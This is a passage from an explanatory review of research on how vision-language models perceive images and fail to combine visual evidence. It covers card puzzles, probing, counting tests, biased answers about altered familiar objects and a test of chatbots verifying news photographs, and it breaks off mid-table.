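Probes show only that information is present, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether changing a model's internal state would change its decision. They made one wrong card in a puzzle tempting by giving it a low cost, a low weight and the required color. The card was still incompatible with the others, so the correct answer stayed the same. They kept the pairs of puzzles in which the model answered the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.

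They then ran the altered puzzle again and, at one layer of the model, replaced its internal states for the prompt with those from the original puzzle. As a comparison, they used states from an unrelated puzzle that the model had answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, replacement after the first layer restored the right answer in 96% of 99 cases. This is unsurprising, because replacing everything so early is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. Replacement about two-thirds of the way through the network still restored the right answer in 88% of cases, but three layers later it did so in only 3%. States from the unrelated puzzle almost never restored the right answer at any of these layers.

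The researchers also replaced only the states at image positions or only those at text positions. Early in the network, only the image positions mattered. Later, replacing either group helped somewhat, and replacing both helped much more. This fits the idea that information from the picture gradually spreads to the text positions, which self-attention makes possible.

Replacement may stop working at a given layer because the positions where the model writes its answer have already taken information from the prompt in earlier layers, so the experiment does not show that the decision goes wrong at that layer. Dai and colleagues say that they have not identified one layer as the general cause of the failures, or shown that a complete solution was already present. In their appendix they go further and call the central mechanism a "conversion problem", meaning that useful information in the model's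 states does not turn into a valid answer. The probe and replacement results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

The cases are also unusual. In the first batch of 3,000 eight-card pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model got both versions wrong in 2,828, and only 76 met the condition that it be right before the change and wrong after it. The experiment therefore examines how a tempting card misleads a model that had the right answer, but most eight-card failures happen without a tempting card. For each of the other models, the eight-card results come from only 6 to 13 pairs.

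### What made the decisions better

#### Instructions and explicit reasoning

Asking a model to be more careful had mixed effects. When Dai and colleagues told Gemma-3-12B to reconsider its answer, its score rose from 24.75% to 61.75% on six-card puzzles and from 14% to 30.5% on eight-card puzzles. The same instruction reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's eight-card score from 11.75% to zero, and the researchers note that it often led to answers outside the required format. Asking models to copy out all the cards before choosing helped with some four-card puzzles but none of the eight-card ones. Adding a step to verify the choice made little difference.

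Letting a model work through the puzzle in writing helped far more. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer model, went through every card and constraint before answering, its success rate on 195 eight-card puzzles rose from 5.64% to 48.21%. The reasoning corrected 89 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong.

Dai and colleagues conclude from the 51.79% of runs that failed that a sizeable integration gap remains even with explicit reasoning, but most of those runs failed because they didn't end in an answer the scoring program could read. Only 104 of the 195 runs with reasoning (53.33%) produced a readable answer, and 94 of those answers were valid, so the model was right about 90% of the time when it gave a usable answer. The unfinished puzzles may have been harder, so 90% is probably too high an estimate for all 195. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that the model usually combines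 the facts wrongly when it can reason before answering.

Other researchers have also found that reasoning models lose marks by not finishing. *KMMMU* (2026), which tests models on Korean exam-style questions, examined 25 mathematics and statistics questions that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B got right and the reasoning version got wrong. In 18 of them, the reasoning was not obviously worse, but the model stopped before settling on a final answer. In a more extreme case, reported by Dai and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B used up its token budget in every run and got almost nothing right. That result shows that the budget was too small, but not how well the model combines evidence.

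Written reasoning helps, but models may do less of it when a problem comes as a picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares the same problems as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per response to text but only 32 to images, and calculation errors were about 1.5 times as common with images across the models tested. Training models to reason from images closed much of the gap. When a user uploads a receipt and gets an immediate verdict, the model may therefore be performing at its worst.

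#### Leaving the decision to a solver

Dai and colleagues got their best results with Extract–Solve, a method in which the model only copies the cards into a structured list, and a conventional program checks every combination and makes the decision. With eight cards, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 11.75% to 96.75%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 5.75% to 92.25% and Gemma-3-12B's from 14% to 89.5%.

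This comparison is better evidence for an integration gap than the reading questions are, because the program used the same lists the models had tried to choose from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 10.5% of the time when choosing from its own list, while the program was right 96.75% of the time using that list. The facts were in the model's own output, so the failure must have come after reading.

The method fails when the list is incomplete. Gemma-3-4B left out at least one card in 1,151 of 1,200 lists across the three larger puzzle sizes, and its eight-card score fell from 10.25% to 0.5% with the solver. Qwen2.5-VL-3B omitted cards from 252 of its 400 four-card lists, so it did better on those puzzles without the solver. But in all 3,137 cases where the solver found exactly one valid set in a list, that set was correct. Only 61.5% of Gemma-3-12B's eight-card lists were completely accurate, but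 many of the errors were in cards that did not affect the answer.

The researchers gave the program the constraints in machine-readable form, so the method did not test whether a model could work out the rules itself. They also decided how to interpret differently formatted lists after seeing the models' output. Neither choice is likely to explain the 85-point improvement, but many real tasks have no list of exact rules to give to a program.

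Separating the steps can help even without a solver. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, showed models four playing cards in order and asked where a new card belonged. The model either answered from the picture in one call, or named the cards in a first call and worked out the answer from those names in a second. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the cards perfectly but scored 57.6% from the picture and 74.4% in two calls. The gap nearly disappeared in the 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 96% and 97.2%. Copying out the cards may not have helped in the eight-card puzzles because the second step there was a difficult search and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

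### Stronger models

Dai and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models, which are far more capable than the eight they used. The closest comparable experiment on stronger models is *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The models tried to solve whole levels, and separate tests measured whether each model could recognize objects, locate them, predict the result of one move and track a position over many moves.

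GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored above 86% on all of these tests. When they had to plan a whole solution from a picture in one response, GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of the levels and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2%. Giving them the board as text changed those figures by less than five percentage points, so misreading was not the main problem. GPT-6.1's success rate from pictures fell from 78.7% on levels with one box to 45.3% on levels with three. When the models could move a few steps at a time and see the updated board, 131 of the 140 remaining failures ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

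These results suggest that the gap persists in stronger models on harder problems, although Zhang and colleagues did not restrict their scores to levels where a model had passed every smaller test. The gap depends heavily on the task. On mazes, where a wrong move can be undone, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 97.8% from a picture in one response, and GPT-6.1 solved 89.3%. With updated boards, they solved 100% and 99.6%.

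The smaller models in the same study often failed before planning began. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B located objects correctly in 83.3% of text boards but only 23.3% of pictures. Adding row and column labels raised its accuracy on pictures to 75.4%, so the model had trouble counting squares. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the parts of the model that process images, leaving its language model unchanged, its success rate at Sokoban with updated boards rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. For this model, an important part of the apparent integration gap came from misreading the images.

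Three other open models correctly predicted the result of a move in 89% to 98% of cases when told what was in the two squares ahead of the player, but in only 22% to 30% when given the whole board as text. They could apply the rule but could not reliably find the two facts it required.

Stronger models also struggle to find the right evidence on more realistic tasks. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a test of multi-step scientific reasoning from images, analyzes the errors of eight models. Failures to access or locate evidence caused 40.1% of the errors overall, and 37% for Claude Opus 4.8. Misinterpreting the evidence caused 27.5%, and extracting visual information wrongly only 3.1%. The card puzzles avoid most of this difficulty because all the relevant facts are printed clearly in one picture and the prompt states every rule.

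### How people do

Dai and colleagues did not test people, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 20% on eight cards is. The nearest comparison is *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016), which studied how people solve the knapsack problem. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, they had 10 to 12 items and up to five minutes per problem, and a computer added up the weights and values for them. Even so, only a minority found the best set, and those who did appeared not to realize it. Performance fell as the problems became more complex.

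People therefore have trouble with this kind of search too, but the card puzzle is easier in two ways. It has fewer items, and anyone who finds the valid set can confirm it by checking the rules, whereas a knapsack player cannot easily tell whether a better set exists. A careful person with a pencil would probably solve most eight-card puzzles. A fairer comparison with the main experiment would be someone who had to answer at a glance, and that person might do no better than the models did without written reasoning.

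People do far better than leading models on some other visual problems. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 problems, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. But the test did not establish whether the models had read the relevant facts correctly, so the difference does not measure how well they combine those facts.

### Exact rules and uncertain evidence

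In the card puzzles, the facts are certain and the rules absolute, whereas judging where a photograph was taken means weighing uncertain clues. A model might weigh a few clues well even if it is bad at searching through 56 combinations. It might also solve every card puzzle and still give too much weight to a name printed on a tourist's bag.

The experiment also does not measure overconfidence, because the models returned only a list of items, with no indication of confidence. A closer test of photograph verification would give models clues of known strength, check that they had read each one, and compare their verdicts and confidence with the result of Bayes' rule.

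## Tests of perception: what models see, miss and fail to use

The card puzzles displayed every fact in clear type, so a model was unlikely to miss one. Details in photographs are easier to miss. When a model gives the wrong verdict on a photograph, the decisive detail may never have reached its language model, or may have reached it without affecting the answer. A sharper image or a better vision encoder can help only in the first case.

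### Early signs

The problem is older than chatbots that accept images. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built an image classifier that scored small patches of a photograph separately, ignored their arrangement, and added up the scores. It named objects surprisingly well. Patches of fur, a wet nose and a floppy ear are enough to suggest "dog" wherever they are in the picture, so a high score for naming objects does not show that a classifier uses the arrangement of an image's parts.

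In 2022, Yuksekgonul and co-authors found a similar weakness in models that match images with captions. The models were often insensitive to word order and to relations between objects, so they could rate "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" as about equally good matches for a picture. Many later vision-language models used vision encoders from models of this type.

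### Seven simple tasks

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested perception with as little else as possible. Their test, BlindTest, has seven tasks:

- counting how often two lines cross
- deciding whether two circles overlap or touch
- naming the letter that a red oval surrounds in a word
- counting overlapping circles or pentagons
- counting squares nested inside each other
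- counting the rows and columns of a grid
- counting the single-colored routes between two stations on a simple subway map

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. The researchers assumed that people would score 100%.

In the task with the red oval, every model could spell out the whole word, even with the oval on top of it. But the models could not reliably locate the oval among the letters. They named the circled letter correctly only about 79% of the time, and their wrong answers were often a neighboring letter.

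Crowding caused many of the counting errors. When the researchers moved overlapping circles apart, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 30% to 96% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 66% to 100%, so both models could count and interpret the question. The other two improved less, GPT-4o to 66% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 51%. Gemini had a different problem, a tendency to answer "5". It counted five overlapping circles correctly every time but never got six right, and when it miscounted a larger number, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models associated the picture with the Olympic logo, which has five rings.

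Written reasoning helped a lot with the card puzzles but made little difference here. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75%, and its reasoning version scored 71.59%. In one example with eight circles, the reasoning version answered seven, wrote that it would count again, and then answered seven again. Reasoning in text can combine facts a model has already extracted from an image, but it cannot correct a miscount unless the model gets new information from the image.

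### Comparing, searching and following a line

Each BlindTest picture is small and simple. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) designed three tasks that require a model to connect evidence from distant parts of an image. In April and May 2025 they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and several open models at the highest reasoning settings, with solved examples in the prompt. They also ran o3 on the main version of each task.

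| Task | Version | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two images | Connected shapes | 50% | No model significantly above chance |
| | Unconnected shapes | 50% | The three leading models improved by 12–17% |
| | Object in the same position | 50% | About the same improvement |
| Jumping from clue to clue | Two, three or four steps | 9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini well above chance, most others close to it |
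| Following a wire | Five wire colors | 14% | All but Llama 3.2 above chance |
| | All wires the same color | 14% | Best score 27% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| | A different color for each wire | 14% | All but Llama 3.2 better than with five colors |

In the comparison task, the first image shows an object made of two to six simple shapes. The second shows it moved, turned or resized, with some unrelated shapes added, and in half the cases one part of the object has also shifted. The model has to say whether the same object appears in both. Fact-checkers make a similar comparison when they check a new photograph of a place against an older one. Berman and Deng suggest that the stronger models can compare separate shapes but do not examine the parts of a connected object closely. When the object stayed in the same position, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all 11 cases where it wrote more than ten tokens.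 The sample is small and those cases may have been easier, but the result is consistent with the suggestion that the model sometimes answers before making full use of its visual abilities.

The clue task is a scavenger hunt on a grid of colored shapes. Each shape has a label naming another shape, such as "red square", and the model must follow the labels for a few steps and report the color of the shape it ends on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only a few points above chance. The paper contradicts itself about o3, grouping it with the two best models in one passage and with Claude in another.

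The models had more trouble keeping track of what was where than reading the labels. o4-mini and two small open models each read the label in the top-left shape correctly in 20 out of 20 images. But in one example, o4-mini copied every label correctly and attached the labels to the wrong shapes and colors. Berman and Deng examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's first 20 responses and found that every mistake came from confusing a shape with a similar one nearby.

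After a wrong turn, about 30% of labels refer to a shape that is not on the grid. Such a label should reveal the earlier mistake, but Berman and Deng saw no model use this signal to correct itself.

In the wire task, the model has to say which component a wire leads to. Scores depended heavily on color, probably because a model can find the other end of the only green wire without following it. If a model traces wires, long wires and extra crossings should cause more mistakes, especially when all the wires look alike. The results of the three leading models roughly fit that pattern, so these models may have been tracing wires badly or using a subtler shortcut.

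An evaluator on the research team scored 100% on the main versions of the comparison and clue tasks and 99.5% on the wire task. A single evaluator from the team that designed the test is a weak baseline, but the models scored so far below it that a better baseline would hardly change the conclusion.

### Too much local detail

Too much detail can also make a model miss what a picture shows. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with a figure or word hidden in the overall pattern of light and dark. A person may see it by squinting or stepping back. Models missed the hidden figures and words in the full-size images but recognized over 99% of them after the researchers shrank the images.

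Shrinking an image adds no information, so the full-size picture already contained what the models needed. The natural explanation is that small features such as leaves and windows dominated the models' interpretation of the scene and hid the larger pattern. The result does not show which part of the model failed. The vision encoder itself could have missed the hidden figure at full size, where it may cover hundreds of patches rather than the few it covers in a small image.

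Shrinking images would make a number plate or distant sign unreadable, so it is not a general remedy. Image size also doesn't affect every task. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues got similar results at three image sizes when they asked models about crossing lines and overlapping circles.

### A familiar whole and a wrong detail

Models sometimes identify the whole correctly but get a detail wrong, which is the reverse of the error this subject is best known for. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. They also used altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, as well as grids with one cell that broke the pattern.

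Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. The 17.05% average overstates their performance because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. They averaged 11.4% on the six counting tasks alone, and 2.1% on counting animals' legs.

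The models could have scored perfectly on ordinary pictures without counting anything, because a model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" without examining its legs. Relying on recognition in this way is a serious weakness in verification tasks, since a forgery is often a familiar object with one wrong detail.

The backgrounds contributed to the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed them, average accuracy rose to 38.14%. The picture itself can also create the misleading expectation. In the patterned grids, which the researchers invented for the test, 43.45% of answers about the odd cell matched the pattern of the neighboring cells.

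#### Warnings and second attempts

Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised their average by 1.87 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. For a more explicit hint, the researchers showed two models examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. But three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, so always answering "five" would have scored about 75%, and GPT-4.1 may have improved by guessing.

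With the same hint, the share of cases in which o4-mini gave the familiar number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%. But it was right only 8.30% of the time, so most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. If prior knowledge had merely been overriding a correct count, reducing its influence should have improved accuracy much more.

Tools for cropping and enlarging images barely helped o4-mini, because it used them on only 29.66% of questions. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell as reasoning grew longer. Models may write more about harder questions, so the decline does not prove that too much reasoning causes mistakes.

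People also made mistakes when they had little time, scoring from about 45% to 96%, though they counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

#### Confident and consistent errors

The models' stated confidence gave almost no warning of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 16.23% of the time over five runs, but reported an average confidence of 97.77% when asked afterwards. For o4-mini, the figures were 19.54% and 84.73%. The errors were also consistent. Claude gave its most common answer 94.75% of the time, so a system that asks twice and abstains if the answers disagree would have caught few of the errors.

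### Looking for the detail inside the model

These results do not show whether the vision encoder missed the fifth leg or the language model failed to use it. An earlier version of the paper left this question open. The later version tries to answer it with probes, as other researchers had done for simpler pictures.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion. The probes detected whether circles overlapped and counted line crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right 33% to 84% of the time. The researchers concluded that the encoder had captured the answer but the language model had failed to express it. However, they probed only two of the seven tasks, and neither model was one of the four that averaged 58%.

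The next table shows the dog-breed result described earlier alongside other results from Chandhok and colleagues for the same version of LLaVA-1.5, and results from Vo and colleagues for the small LLaVA-OneVision model. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | Model | Probe on the encoder | Probe after projection | Model's answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which breed of dog? | LLaVA-1.5 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
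| How many objects, from one to four? | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Above, below, left or right? | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 25 |
| Four legs or five? | LLaVA-OneVision | 95.3 | 91.2 | 49.7 | 50 |
| Four rectangles or five? | LLaVA-OneVision | 99.4 | 98.4 | 65.5 | 50 |

In four of the five rows, the probes did better than the model, which suggests that the model failed to use information it had. A probe at the last layer of LLaVA-OneVision's language model still distinguished four legs from five 89% of the time, so the information was present until just before the answer. But for dog breeds, a probe on the output of LLaVA-1.5's language model was right only 25.9% of the time, so by then the information had either been lost or changed into a form the probe could not decode.

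Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorized knowledge. The last row suggests that this model was also bad at turning visual information into a count, even when it had no memorized number to rely on. A picture has no usual number of rectangles, yet the model distinguished four from five only 65.5% of the time.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

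As with the card puzzles, a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe's task is also easier than the model's. Vo and colleagues trained theirs on 5,598 labeled pictures to make one distinction, four legs or five, while the model had to work out from the question what to look for and then answer in words. With enough training examples, a probe may learn to solve a task that the model never solves. To check for this, Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. If a probe did well even on those, its success with the real labels would mean little, because it could come from the probe's own ability to learn.

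Shuffling cannot rule out that a probe relies on the wrong cue. In their main test, Vo and colleagues made the five-legged animals by having an image generator add a leg to a four-legged one, and they made the probe's pictures the same way. Editing may leave faint traces, and if only the five-legged animals were edited, the probe could have learned to detect those traces rather than the extra leg. A program could draw the rectangles without such traces, so that result is more secure.

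A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In the spatial relations row, LLaVA-1.5 answered more accurately than the probe on its encoder, and a 13-billion-parameter version reached 74%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, and a language model given no picture scored 25.6%, about the chance rate. The encoder's output must therefore have contained more information about position than the probe detected. One likely reason is that the probe averaged over the whole image, which blurs each object's position. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the models' weakness on spatial relations to the encoder, but these figures suggest that their probe underestimated the encoder.

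A probe's results also depend on the pictures used to train it. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped, it also worked on circles with larger gaps or overlaps. A probe trained on the easier pictures, using the same encoder, did poorly on the harder ones.

Comparing models that share an encoder avoids some of these problems. The versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters use the same type of encoder. The larger version was much better at naming the circled letter, so the smaller version's errors were probably due partly to its language model.

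*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next step. In the deeper layers, attention often concentrated on the region containing the evidence even when the model answered wrongly, and highlighting that region improved the answers. The improvement is stronger evidence than the attention pattern, because a model can attend to the right region without extracting the right fact from it. Vo and colleagues also observed models answering wrongly while attending to the correct region.

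### Things that have no name

A model may fail to use visual information because it has no word for what it sees. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to match a marked point or shape in one image with one of four options in another. Some of the points and shapes had common names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, while others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame or a random squiggle.

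The researchers compared the models' answers with a simple internal match. They took the model's vectors for the marked item and each option, and chose the option with the most similar vectors. This method needs no training, so it cannot learn the task as a probe can. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, were as follows (chance is 25%):

| Items to match | Model's best answers | Internal match |
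|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Faces of celebrities | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 74.1% |

For parts and shapes, the gap between the two methods was much larger when the items had no names. For faces, the gap was almost the same with and without names in this model, but differed more in the smallest Qwen model.

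The internal match had two advantages over the model. The researchers gave it the markers' locations, which the model had to find itself, and they reported its result from the best-performing layer. Difficulty finding the markers cannot explain the squiggle result, however, because the same model was almost perfect with familiar shapes.

Written reasoning reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Because the shapes had no suitable names, the models described them in words, often inaccurately, and then compared the descriptions. A photograph may pose the same problem when the best evidence is the outline of a ridge or the pattern of cracks in a wall.

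#### Teaching a name or teaching the comparison

Shahgir and colleagues also changed the models, which gives stronger evidence about the cause than examining their internal states. They taught the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that did not involve comparing two images. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup", and to 62.8% when they were random strings of characters. The model could then reason that both shapes were a "brick" and therefore matched. Gemma 3 4B also improved, but it did better with random strings than with ordinary words.

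The small Qwen model did not need names to match images. After the researchers trained it directly on 1,000 image pairs, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles of similar complexity. It also matched 62.8% to 99.4% of mazes, depending on their size, although it had never trained on mazes. The architecture therefore allows direct visual comparison, and the original failure came at least partly from training.

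### Failing to see or failing to know

A model can also recognize something correctly but lack a fact that the conclusion depends on. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) used a sequence of tests to sort such errors. The tests covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and used 6,979 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals.

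One question was where an insect in a photograph came from. To check whether the model could recognize the insect, the researchers first asked whether it was a pale tussock moth, then tried three wrong names. They counted the moth as recognized if the model said yes to the right name and no to the others. If the model recognized the moth but got its origin wrong, they asked about the origin again, this time naming the moth. A correct answer then meant that the model had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer meant that it probably had not learned the fact.

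In this example the model recognized the moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but placed it on the east coast of North America. In another, a model placed the Mukden Palace in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. Both locations are wrong, but correcting the first requires knowing where the moth lives, while correcting the second requires better recognition of the palace.

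Confirming a name is easier than producing one, so a model may agree that a picture shows a pale tussock moth but be unable to name the moth unprompted. Some of the errors that the researchers place after recognition may therefore be failures of recognition. The researchers warn that their categories describe how a model behaved in the tests and do not establish the cause of each error. They created the cases of poor visual evidence by degrading clear pictures until recognition failed, so the proportions do not show how often poor images cause errors in ordinary use.

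The sorting may still be useful. The team trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model began answering, then chose a matching remedy, such as repairing the image, helping with recognition or supplying a fact. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points in a first experiment. The probes were weakest at separating facts the model had learned but could not recall from facts it had not learned.

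### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and some of the weaknesses were already shrinking. On BlindTest, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.48% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75%. The much newer GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were good at recognizing and locating objects in the Sokoban study, but those boards contain only a few kinds of objects on a regular grid, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle unusual images, such as one of a five-legged dog.

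Errors caused by expectations were more persistent in 2025. Vo and colleagues found similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. In two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often. But larger models were better at using visual information in the matching tests. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on named object parts rose from 57.4% to 65.3%, while the internal match stayed at about 69%. A larger language model may therefore make better use of the same visual information but also have stronger expectations about it.

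Training on the missing skill may matter more than size. Models trained explicitly to count, including Moondream-2B and Molmo-72B, averaged 36.02% on the altered pictures, about twice the score of the five leading models.

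## Field tests: chatbots asked to verify news photographs

News photographs are harder to test with than rows of circles or altered images of dogs because they contain many clues of different strengths, and nobody has a complete list of what a model should notice. People do ask chatbots about them, for example by tagging Grok on social media and asking whether an image is real.

### The Tow Center test

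In 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested seven chatbots for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. They chose ten pictures by professional photojournalists, all showing the kind of news event that attracts misinformation. They asked the chatbots to confirm whether each picture was real and give its location, date and source. A fact-checker could find these details fairly quickly by running a reverse image search and following the links.

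The seven chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking). An answer counted as a success only if the location, date and photographer were all correct. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) met that standard.

The 280 queries covered seven chatbots and ten photographs, or four queries for each combination. The article does not explain how the four differed. It compares answers with and without modes such as Deep Research, in which a chatbot searches for longer, and answers to a downloaded photograph with answers to a screenshot of it. The four queries may have been the combinations of two modes and two file types, but this is a guess. Because the 280 answers concern the same ten photographs, they are much weaker evidence than answers about 280 different photographs would be.

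GPT-5 got just over a quarter of its answers fully right. If each chatbot answered 40 queries, GPT-5 had about 11 fully right answers, which leaves about three among the other six chatbots' 240.

The standard was also strict. A chatbot could correctly work out a picture's location and date from the scene and still fail, because the scene doesn't identify the photographer. The chatbots did best on location, worse on date and worst on the photographer, so they must have located more than 5% of the pictures correctly. The 5% figure therefore measures how well they could trace a published photograph, and only partly how well they could interpret one.

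### One flood, two verdicts

One of the ten photographs shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on October 30, 2024. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press. A Google reverse image search finds news articles that used the picture and credited him.

Perplexity's Pro Search mode took a longer route. It began with three clues:

- a car's number plate, white with black characters and part of a blue European Union band, which it took to be Spanish
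- stucco walls with stone or brick trim, typical of southern Europe
- muddy brown water like that of the Valencia floods

Perplexity used these clues to write search terms, found the event, and settled on Valencia and the right date. After searching for photographers who had covered the flood, it named Saiz.

None of the three clues would have been enough alone. Most EU countries use white plates with black characters and a blue band, so the plate as Perplexity described it is better evidence for the EU than for Spain. But few recent events match a muddy flood in a southern European city, and one of them was very famous. Its fame may have helped as much as the reasoning did, because this was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity Pro got right.

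Grok's Deep Research mode identified many of the same details, including the number plate, the buildings and the flooding. It also read the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt, took them literally, and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. Since the other clues suggested Europe, it concluded that the picture showed floods in Venice.

Grok gave the shirt far too much weight, the same mistake as with the tourist's bag in the earlier example. It used the clues that pointed to Europe only to choose between two candidates it had already picked because of the shirt, neither of which was Valencia.

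A single photograph cannot show how common this mistake is, but other researchers have produced it on purpose. *GEOCONTEXT* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes SIGNPOST-Bench, a benchmark of images with misleading place names added. The names shift models' guesses by hundreds of kilometers. It also cites HoloGeo, a study in which models gave too much weight to eye-catching landmarks.

An expert, by contrast, can rely on an unremarkable object. Georgia Tech describes how Radu Casapu, a world champion at the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, places a rural scene. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus fit northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. He chooses Galicia because the signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

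Researchers at Georgia Tech built a benchmark with Casapu and other top players, and found that models located images almost as well as the players but had trouble explaining how. Models can therefore weigh such clues well, at least in the kind of scenes used in the game. Their trouble explaining themselves is also a reason to be cautious about Valencia, where the evidence for Grok's mistake comes from Grok's own account of its reasoning.

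#### Errors that lead to more errors

When a chatbot in the Tow Center test got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too. Misidentifying a person could cause the same errors. Most of the chatbots recognized the Vatican in a May 2025 picture of Pope Leo XIV, but mistook him for Pope Francis or Benedict XVI and so inferred the wrong date and photographer.

This failure differs from Grok's. Pope Francis's presence would be a sound reason to infer an earlier date, but the man in the picture was Pope Leo. The Tow Center researchers suspect that the models had seen far fewer pictures of Leo than of earlier popes. If so, the error resembles the one models made when they counted four legs on five-legged dogs.

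### Searching without the picture

Some wrong answers came mainly from the lack of a reverse image search tool. Google's image search and TinEye turn an image's colors, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test instead wrote a description of the picture and searched for that text.

One of the ten photographs shows a wrecked kitchen in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, using Deep Research, identified it as a picture of a shelling-damaged kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Both pictures fit the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". Once the model had reduced the photograph to that phrase, it could not have determined which kitchen the photograph showed, however carefully it weighed the evidence. It could still have caught the mistake by comparing the two pictures,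 but models were also bad at comparing images in Berman and Deng's tests.

GPT-5 occasionally appeared to run a real reverse image search and gave correct links to pages that contained the photograph. The Tow Center researchers think this partly explains why it did better than the other chatbots. But it did not search this way consistently and was still often wrong.

#### How much the missing facts matter

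In *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) tried giving models the missing facts. Their dataset has 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages, taken from the work of 22 fact-checking organizations. In one task, a model is given an image and has to decide whether a claim about it is true. The table shows the results for English claims as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both false alarms and misses.

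| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image and claim | 71.9 | 68.8 |
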